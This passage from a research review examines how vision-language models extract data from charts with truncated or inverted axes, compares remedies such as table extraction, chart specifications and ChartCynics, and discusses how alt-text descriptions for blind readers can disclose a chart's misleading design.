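The differences are large, though the samples are small. To read a truncated bar chart, a model only has to line up the top of each bar with the axis. With an inverted axis, it has to drop its usual assumption about which way values increase, or the table it extracts will repeat the chart's misleading impression. From the two versions of a chart of CD shipments, InternVL2.5 extracted one table in which shipments rose from 33 to 90 and another in which they fell from 50 to 15. A text-only model given the wrong table cannot detect the mistake.

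Some wrong tables still led to right answers. This typically happened when the correct option was that the chart didn't contain enough information, and the text-only model chose it because the table had missing or wrong values. In the sample of 30 charts, 6 of the 10 correct answers based on DePlot's tables came from incorrect tables. For InternVL2.5, 3 of the 13 correct answers did. A description has no such option, so one written from the same tables would contain the wrong numbers.

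The method can also lower a strong model's accuracy. When GPT-5 mini extracted the tables and the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B answered from them, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on ordinary ones. The drop mostly reflects Qwen2.5 7B's weakness, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 mini would answer from its own tables. Still, it shows that the gains of 15 points or more came from models that had a lot of room to improve.

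### A specification that keeps the axis

Mahbub and colleagues extracted more than the data. They used two "agents," which are separate calls to the same kind of model. The first writes a structured specification of the chart, modeled on Vega-Lite, a language for defining charts in text. The specification records the data, the chart type, the visual encoding, the axis properties and ranges, and whether the chart is 3D, and it has an optional field for visual warnings. The prompt contains no hint that the chart might be misleading.

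The second agent uses both the image and the specification to answer the question. For the home-sales chart, the specification could list the two sales figures, an axis from 15,000 to 16,500, and a warning that the axis doesn't start at zero. From these, the second agent could work out how much sales actually rose and how much the chart exaggerates the rise.

The table gives the Deception Score of each model (lower is better) when it answered directly and when it used the two agents.

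| Model | Direct answer | Two agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 | −76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 | −49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 | −46% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 | −41% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 0.339 | −40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 | −35% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 | −25% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 0.513 | −20% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 | +10% |
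| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 | +24% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest percentage improvement, but it started with little error. GPT-4o's score fell more than three times as much in absolute terms. GPT-4o still did badly on inverted axes, where its score fell only from 1.97 to 1.35. Qwen3-VL 32B improved more on inverted axes (from 2.11 to 0.95) but got worse on truncated ones (from 0.15 to 0.30).

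These scores don't show whether the method makes models worse at reading faithful charts. The Deception Score subtracts the error on the faithful chart from the error on the misleading one, so it falls if the error on faithful charts rises. Suppose a model is off by 1.0 steps on misleading charts and 0.5 on faithful ones, for a score of 0.5. If extraction errors raised the error on faithful charts to 0.7, the score would drop to 0.3 without any improvement on misleading charts. Mahbub and colleagues compare the two setups only by this score.

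They also examined 50 misleading charts to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro improved and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't. Sometimes Flash extracted a wrong value. In other cases, its first agent correctly identified the inverted axis, but its second agent still based its answer on the direction of the line. This second failure resembles what Tonglet and colleagues found when they gave models the axes along with the image.

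The warnings field is the part of this method closest to disclosure. Mahbub and colleagues report that models often used it to flag truncated axes, inverted scales and stretched charts without being asked to look for them. They don't report how often this happened, or how many warnings appeared on the faithful charts. Models raise many false alarms when asked directly, so those counts would matter a great deal in deciding whether to pass the warnings on to readers.

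### Checking the axes before seeing the question

A third approach centers on inspecting the chart's design. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ChartCynics, a system that examines a chart along two paths and then combines the results.

On the vision path, software crops and enlarges the title, legend and axes. A model checks these images against a list of known misleaders without seeing the question, so that it can't look for evidence to support an answer it already favors. It then writes a diagnosis and an instruction. In the paper's example, which fits the home-sales chart exactly, the diagnosis is that the axis starts at 15,000, and the instruction is to ignore the heights and read the tick values.

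On the data path, another program converts the chart's text and numbers into a structured document. The system treats numbers printed on bars or points as reliable and numbers inferred from the axis as doubtful. A final model combines the two paths in five steps:

1. It restates the instruction from the diagnosis.
2. It matches the extracted numbers to the items in the question.
3. It identifies the type of misleader.
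4. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient to answer.
5. It explains why the answer that the design encourages is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 305 questions from Misleading ChartQA and on 110 misleading charts from earlier studies. The table shows the share of correct answers without extra training.

| Model | Misleading ChartQA, alone | With ChartCynics | Earlier studies' charts, alone | With ChartCynics |
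|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.6% | 60.7% | 35.5% | 47.5% |
| o4-mini | 55.1% | 71.8% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2% | 71.7% | 62.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5% | 81.3% | 68.2% | 86.4% |

Training raised Qwen3-VL 8B further, to 74.4% and 64.5%. The model first learned from worked solutions written by a larger model, then from a reward system that gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted two for the answer the misleading design encouraged. The solutions came from other examples in Misleading ChartQA, so the improvement on the second set of charts is better evidence that the training generalizes.

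The size of the gain without training is less certain. Another table in the paper lists 52.1% for the standard model on the same benchmark, which would reduce Qwen's improvement from 15.1 points to 8.5. That table also suggests that both paths contribute, since the whole system scored 60.7%, compared with 46.9% for the extracted text alone and 57.4% for the image with enlarged pictures of its parts.

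Zhang and colleagues also retested the two remedies that worked best in Tonglet and colleagues' study. On Misleading ChartQA, table-based answering improved Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy by only 3.6 points, and redrawing lowered it by 1.3 points. The results don't contradict each other, because Qwen3-VL started with a much higher score than the models in the original study and the benchmarks differ. But together with the GPT-5 mini result, they suggest that simply replacing the image with a table helps newer models much less.

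On 122 ordinary charts, the untrained system answered 94.3% of questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a model specialized in charts. A comparison with the same underlying model working alone would be more useful, because only that would show whether looking for tricks makes a model worse at reading ordinary charts.

### When the extracted numbers are wrong

All of these methods depend on reading values, which is hardest when the designer hasn't printed them. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the right rows and columns for 97% of 200 charts. Its average error in the numbers was 1.3% on 50 charts with printed values, and rose to 7.2% when the researchers removed those values. Wang and colleagues noticed that models writing free descriptions also often misread bar heights and line positions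 on charts without printed values.

Small errors in reading a chart can be serious when the change it shows is also small. On the 800 bar charts in He, Peng and colleagues' benchmark, which had no printed values, the most accurate model was off by an average of 3.8% of the chart's largest value. For home sales, that would be about 620 homes, most of the actual increase of 794.

A truncated axis can make this problem smaller. Suppose a model misplaces the top of each bar by up to 2% of the axis range:

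| Axis | Largest error per bar | Possible extracted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18,000 | 360 homes | 0.5% to 10.0% |
| 15,000 to 16,500 | 30 homes | 4.7% to 5.5% |

The truncated chart exaggerates the rise for anyone who compares the bars, but it also magnifies small differences, which makes the values easier for a model to read against the axis. This probably contributes to InternVL2.5's success with truncated charts. A model can therefore extract accurate data from a chart that badly misleads people.

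High extraction scores can also hide errors that would spoil a description. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine models on 300 artificial charts. They scored between 79.1% and 96.0%, compared with 74.3% for DePlot. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true one, even if it is attached to the wrong label. A table that gave home sales as 15,509 in 2015 and 15,510 in 2016 would get full marks despite showing almost no growth, and so would a table with the two years swapped.

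Data is also harder to extract from crowded charts. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) reports that models overlook or merge points that lie close together. He, Peng and colleagues removed charts with heavy overlap from their benchmark because nobody could estimate the values, so their results don't cover such charts.

Models become less reliable as they write out long tables of chart data. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) had five models list the points on dense scatter plots from biomedical papers. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 61.4% of the points in the first quarter of its output lay close to a point that people had marked, compared with 49.1% in the last quarter. The annotators hadn't marked every point, which lowers both figures, but accuracy also declined on artificial charts for which every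 point was recorded. Dividing each chart into 12 tiles helped one model find more of the points (67% instead of 48%) but didn't make its output more accurate.

Some models also listed points where the plots had none. Goel and colleagues left a rectangle empty in 60 artificial plots, and Claude Haiku 4.5 placed points inside it in 48 of them. GPT-5.6 Luna placed 9 points in the empty areas across all 60 plots, but 651 when the prompt stated a minimum number of points to list. A description based on such a table would leave out a gap that any sighted reader could see. The invented points have the same format as real ones, so a format check won't catch them.

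One partial solution is to extract the table several times. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) proposes taking the median of the repeated readings for each cell and using their spread as a measure of uncertainty. If a model reads a bar as 16,100, 16,300 and 16,900, the median is 16,300, and the wide spread is a reason for caution. This should work well for random errors but would do little if the model misreads an inverted axis the same way every time, because the readings would agree and the wrong values would look certain.

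### From extracted data to a description

Even a perfect extraction limits what a description can include. For the home-sales chart, the result depends on what the writing model receives:

| Input | Possible description |
|---|---|
| Table only | "Home sales rose 5.1%." |
| Chart redrawn from zero | "Home sales rose 5.1%, and the two bars are almost the same height." |
| Specification with the axis range | "Home sales rose 5.1%. The axis starts at 15,000, so the second bar is about two and a half times as tall as the first." |

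A table of the extracted data leaves out the axis, so a description based on it corrects the chart's distortion without telling the reader. Redrawing the chart can be worse, because a sentence about the bars may be true of the new chart but false of the published one. A chart specification makes it possible to disclose the distortion, since a program can use it to calculate the ratio of the bars, but the model may still leave that ratio out of its description.

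The tests of these remedies all scored answers to preset questions, so none of them measured that decision. ChartCynics produces a diagnosis that could be used almost unchanged as the first half of a disclosure, but it is scored only on its final answer.

A description written from a table can also describe the table instead of the chart. In Huang and colleagues' study, some of GPT-4's captions mentioned "columns" and "entries", which were parts of the table GPT-4 had received rather than the chart readers were looking at.

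## Descriptions that tell the reader how the chart is drawn

A chart specification can record where an axis starts, but the model still has to explain how that affects what the reader sees. A full disclosure includes the misleading feature, the size of its effect and the correct reading. For the home-sales chart, the model would explain that the axis starts at 15,000, that this exaggerates the height of the second bar, and that the true rise is 5.1%.

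Readers will think a description contradicts itself if it mentions the bars and the 5.1% but not the axis. If it mentions the axis and the bars but leaves out the 5.1%, they will know not to trust the picture but won't know what happened to sales.

A program can calculate the effect of truncating a bar chart's axis. If *a* and *b* are the two values and *c* is the start of the axis, the second bar is (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*) times as tall as the first. Here that is 1,303/509, or 2.56. An inverted axis has no such ratio, so the description has to state that the axis reverses the apparent direction of the trend.

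### One chart at two lengths

Suppose a county publishes a line chart of road deaths with the vertical axis upside down, so that 0 is at the top and 80 at the bottom. The chart has no figure for 2020, and the line runs straight from 2019 to 2021.

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 41 | 50 | no figure | 60 | 66 |

A short version, for use as alt text, could read:

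> This line chart shows that road deaths in the county rose 65%, from 40 in 2016 to 66 in 2022. The vertical axis is upside down, so the line falls as deaths rise.

A longer version could read:

> This line chart shows road deaths in the county from 2016 to 2022. Deaths rose 65%, from 40 to 66. The vertical axis is upside down, with 0 at the top and 80 at the bottom, so the line slopes downward and can look like a fall in deaths. The chart has no figure for 2020, and the line runs straight from 2019 to 2021. The figures are 40 in 2016, 42 in 2017, 41 in 2018, 50 in 2019, 60 in 2021 and 66 in 2022.

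Both versions give the rise before they mention the line, because a listener may stop listening early. "The line slopes downward" is true, but anyone who heard only that would get the trend backward. "Upside down" is easier to understand than "inverted" for someone who doesn't work with charts.

The short version leaves out the missing year because the change from 2016 to 2022 doesn't depend on it. If the description included a claim that deaths had risen every year since 2018, it would need to mention the missing year. The long version includes the missing year, the axis range and all six figures, so a listener can check the 65% and discuss the chart with someone who has seen it.

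Neither version calls the chart misleading or includes a guess about why the designer inverted the axis. "Can look like a fall in deaths" is a safe claim about readers, since fewer than one in five students in Rho and colleagues' experiment read inverted line charts correctly.

### What the guidelines ask for

W3C's advice on complex images allows a description to disclose how a chart is drawn, but a writer can follow the advice without checking whether the design distorts the data.

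Other guidelines seem to have the same gap. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026) draws on several of them for a rubric to score alt text, including WCAG, the W3C's web accessibility standard, and the Diagram Center's recommendations. The rubric has eight criteria: the type of figure, its main message, key elements (such as axes), trends, striking features, clarity, detail and context. None of them covers whether the picture gives a false impression. A description of the home-sales chart might get full marks for key elements if it named both axes but didn't say where either one starts.

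### Do readers benefit from being told?

The most direct evidence comes from a tool for line charts that Arlen Fan and colleagues developed at Arizona State University. *Annotating Line Charts in the Wild* (2023), a summary from Skysong Innovations, the university's licensing organization, suggests offering it as a browser extension or an app. The tool reads the text on a chart, recovers the data and checks for a truncated axis, an inverted axis or an unsuitable shape. It then marks any problem on the chart, explains it in a note and shows a corrected version next to the original.

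The tool's shape test is one way to decide when a chart is unusually tall or wide. It calculates the ratio of width to height at which the line's segments would slope at 45 degrees on average, and comments if the chart's actual ratio differs by a factor of more than √10, or about 3.2. A chart of sunspots had a ratio of 2.56 where the tool recommended 14.52, a factor of 5.7.

The patent application *Systems and Methods for Annotating Line Charts in the Wild* (2023) reports an experiment with 122 people. In one part, participants judged whether a value had gone up or down in 11 line charts with inverted axes. Those who saw annotations answered correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for those who didn't. In the other part, participants looked at 11 charts with truncated axes and rated the change from 1 (slight) to 5 (drastic). Annotations shifted the ratings toward the lower end, with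 an odds ratio of 2.25.

The application also claims a much larger effect, that 83 people in 100 would read an inverted chart correctly with the annotations and only 17 without them. Those numbers appear to come from treating an odds ratio as a pair of percentages, and they conflict with the application's own count of answers.

The experiment can't show how much a sentence would help on its own, because the annotated group also saw a corrected chart. Wijnker and colleagues provide better evidence. They had 441 Americans rate the difference between two bars and tested four corrections, two of which relied on text: a warning, and a cue to apply what they knew about reading graphs. Both helped, though less than an accurate chart did. A week later, the corrections still had an effect, but a smaller one. So a written disclosure probably helps sighted readers modestly.

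### Tools that find the fault and redraw the chart

*MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2026) presents a dashboard that covers many more kinds of misleader. A user uploads a chart image, and Claude 3.7 extracts the data. Claude and GPT-4.5 then each check the chart against 74 types of problem, sort what they find into major, minor and potential issues, and explain each one. Each model also writes code for a corrected chart. The user can ask questions in a chat window, request changes, or upload the original data if the extraction went wrong.

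The researchers tested the tool on 360 misleading charts and 90 sound ones. They write in the abstract that it "correctly identifies 96% of visualization issues," but the 96% is an F1 score. The tool found 98% of the real problems, and 94% of the problems it reported were real. Without the structured prompts, the same models had an F1 score of 69%.

These results are far better than those from most tests of whether models recognise misleading charts, and the choice of charts may be part of the reason. The misleading ones came from the collection behind *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), and so did the list of 74 problems that the prompts told the models to look for. Das and Mueller don't report how many of the 90 sound charts the tool wrongly criticised, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform on a normal news site.

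Five visualization experts tried the dashboard and gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 for accuracy and 8.0 for the usefulness of its suggestions. No novices took part, so it is unclear whether the explanations help ordinary readers. The tool takes two to three minutes per chart, and its redrawn charts fixed only 82.5% of the issues it had found.

In *ChartChecker*, Biselli, Hartwig and colleagues (2025) used 10 interviews to help design a browser plug-in for line and bar charts, then watched 15 people use it. People wanted a clear list of the misleading features and a recommended chart beside the original. A screen reader could read out the list, but a blind reader would also need a description of the recommended chart.

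### Letting blind readers explore the chart

A blind reader can explore a chart in a structured form instead of relying on one fixed description. A data table is the simplest such form, but it normally leaves out the axis. A publisher could fix this with a note under the table, such as "The chart's vertical axis starts at 15,000."

Olli is an open-source library that grew out of Zong and colleagues' work on screen readers. It turns the code that defines a chart into a tree that readers navigate with the keyboard. The top level summarizes the chart, the next covers its axes and legend, and lower levels lead to ranges of values and individual data points. A reader who opens the branch for the home-sales chart's vertical axis can learn that it starts at 15,000 without relying on an AI description to include that fact.

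Readers still have to find that branch of the tree and work out why it matters. The tree's wording can also leave out important details. "Values from 0 to 80" would be true of the upside-down axis on the road-deaths chart but would not show which end was at the top. A tree built from code cannot be made for a chart that exists only as an image unless a model first reconstructs the code and gets the axis right. MAIDR adds sound and braille, but these reveal the chart's design only if the software keeps the designer's scale.

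Research seems to be moving toward tools like these. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (Cardia, Angileri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found a shift from single, fixed descriptions to systems with keyboard navigation, conversation, and sound or touch. It recommends letting users control the length of descriptions. This would suit disclosure well, because a reader could hear the short version of the road-deaths description first and open the long one only if the upside-down axis seemed important.

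### Showing where several descriptions differ

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a system that compares descriptions for the reader. It prompts GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe an image three times each. Another model breaks the nine descriptions into separate facts and merges them into one text that shows the alternatives, such as "a marble or glass or wood top," with a count of how often each model gave each answer. A summary then lists where the models' descriptions agree, where they disagree and which details came from only one model.

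Fifteen blind people, six of whom had some light perception, used it to look for unreliable claims about nine images, including a map and graphs. For each image, they received a single description, a plain list of all nine descriptions, or the combined text and summary.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
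| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined display as with a single description. Part of this increase may be because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. Still, the share of flags that were wrong fell from 21% to 11%, so people weren't just becoming suspicious of everything.

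The display is less useful when descriptions omit details. When participants had several descriptions, they treated inconsistency as the sign of an error in at least 94% of the claims they flagged, and many distrusted details that only one or two descriptions included. One participant noticed that only one description mentioned the axes and said, "It is what I need, but I'm not sure if it is correct."

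This is a serious problem if models rarely mention misleading axes. Suppose that each of three models writes one description and leaves out the axis 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three will omit it for 51% of charts (0.8³), and the display will show no disagreement about it. Exactly one will mention it for 38% of charts, and two or more will for 10%. So when the axis appears, usually only one model will have mentioned it, and readers tend to doubt details that come from one model. The system could avoid this by asking all three models about the axis whenever one of them mentions it.

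Participants did notice some omissions in single descriptions, where they flagged 24 claims, 13 of them for a lack of detail. One person who was told about a graph asked, "why doesn't it tell me anything about the x-axis?" So at least some blind readers would welcome a sentence about the axis.

### People who review AI drafts

A sighted person can check a description before it reaches anyone else. At universities, disability services staff often do this work, and they may know little about the subject of a figure. Raees and colleagues asked 12 of these staff to write alt text for figures from research papers on human-computer interaction, first alone and then with ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

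Eleven specialists in the field then rated a selection of the descriptions. On a five-point scale, the AI-assisted ones averaged 4.27 for accuracy, and those written without AI averaged 3.73. The AI-assisted descriptions also scored higher for completeness, clarity and usefulness. For a bar chart of how easily people could guess distorted passwords, the AI-assisted description gives the range of the vertical axis (0% to 100%), while the one written without AI doesn't mention the axis.

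However, the staff did little reviewing. About 65% of their exchanges with ChatGPT were requests to write a description, and fewer than 10% were attempts to improve one. Some accepted the first draft unchanged, and nobody gave the paper back to ChatGPT to check a description against it. The high ratings therefore reflect the quality of the drafts more than the value of human oversight. None of the raters had to rely on the descriptions as a blind reader would, and the study didn't set out to test misleading charts, so it can't show whether the staff would have noticed a missing disclosure.

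A reviewer has an advantage over the model because the chart can mislead them as it would other people. Before reading the draft, they could write down what the chart seems to show, then compare their note with the draft. If they wrote "sales doubled" and the figure in the draft is 5.1%, the draft needs a sentence about the axis.

*Alt4Blind* (Moured, Farooqui and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that helps people write alt text. It finds three charts similar to the one a writer uploads and shows the alt text that people wrote for them. The examples come from a set of 5,000 charts in research papers, chosen for the quality of their alt text. Six people tried the tool, and the three with no background in accessibility particularly liked copying sentences from the examples. If the examples for truncated bar charts never mention truncation, writers could learn to leave it out, while a few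 examples that fully disclose it could teach many people how to word a disclosure. Moured and colleagues didn't test the tool with blind readers and recommend that future studies do so.

### When a disclosure does more harm than good

The sentence about the axis and bars on the home-sales chart has 23 words and takes about eight seconds to hear at 180 words a minute. That is worth the time for one chart that would otherwise mislead, but including a similar sentence in every description would make a report with 40 ordinary charts about five minutes longer. Mentioning inverted axes would add less time overall because they are uncommon. *Misinformed by Visualization* found them comparatively rare even among misleading charts, although the Florida gun-deaths chart is a famous example.

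False warnings are a bigger concern, since models often object to sound charts and designers sometimes have good reasons for breaking a convention. One expert who tried MisVisFix pointed out that financial charts use non-zero baselines on purpose. *Why Change My Design*, a 2023 study of how to explain chart flaws, describes an exercise that shows students why the default axis direction doesn't suit rankings, where a smaller number is better. A chart of a team's league position should have first place at the top, and warning readers that it is upside down would only confuse them.

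A correction can also mislead, as an example from Fan and colleagues' tool shows. A chart titled "Arizona is Running out of Water" plots the level of Lake Mead, which falls from 1,220 to 1,080 feet over 20 years. The axis starts at 1,060, so the line nearly touches the bottom, as if the lake were almost dry. The tool reports that the fall is only about 11% and redraws the chart from zero. But these levels are heights above sea level, not depths of water, so the lake can lose much more than 11% of its water when its surface elevation drops by 11%. The redrawn chart therefore hides the shortage, though the original may exaggerate it.

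Experts and readers will disagree about some charts. A tool's verdict can't settle those disagreements, and it can sound like an accusation. Biselli and colleagues describe their plug-in as guidance, not as the absolute truth about the best way to present data.

A neutral statement such as "The axis runs from 15,000 to 16,500" avoids most of these problems. It is short, implies no accusation, and suits both sound and misleading charts. But readers must work out the effect themselves, and someone who has never seen a bar chart may not realize that the starting point changes the bars' relative heights.

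Adding the effect solves this without passing judgment, as long as the effect is a fact about the drawing. "The second bar is about two and a half times as tall as the first" is something anyone can check with a ruler. The writer still has to decide when the comparison is worth making, and that depends on the subject as well as the axis:

| Chart | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Home sales, bars starting at 15,000 | "The axis starts at 15,000, so the second bar is about two and a half times as tall as the first." |
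| A patient's temperature, 36°C to 41°C | "The axis runs from 36°C to 41°C." |
| A team's league position | "First place is at the top." |
| Road deaths, with 0 at the top | "The axis is upside down, so the line falls as deaths rise." |

A sensible default is to state the axis's range and direction in every long description, which adds only a few words, and to mention the axis's effect in the short description only when it would change what a reader believes about the data. Models can already do the first, provided they read the axis correctly. They often lack the judgment for the second, so a person should check the short descriptions of charts that matter. Even a perfect disclosure would not correct a faulty argument built on a well-drawn chart, which Lisnic and colleagues found to be the more common way of misleading people.
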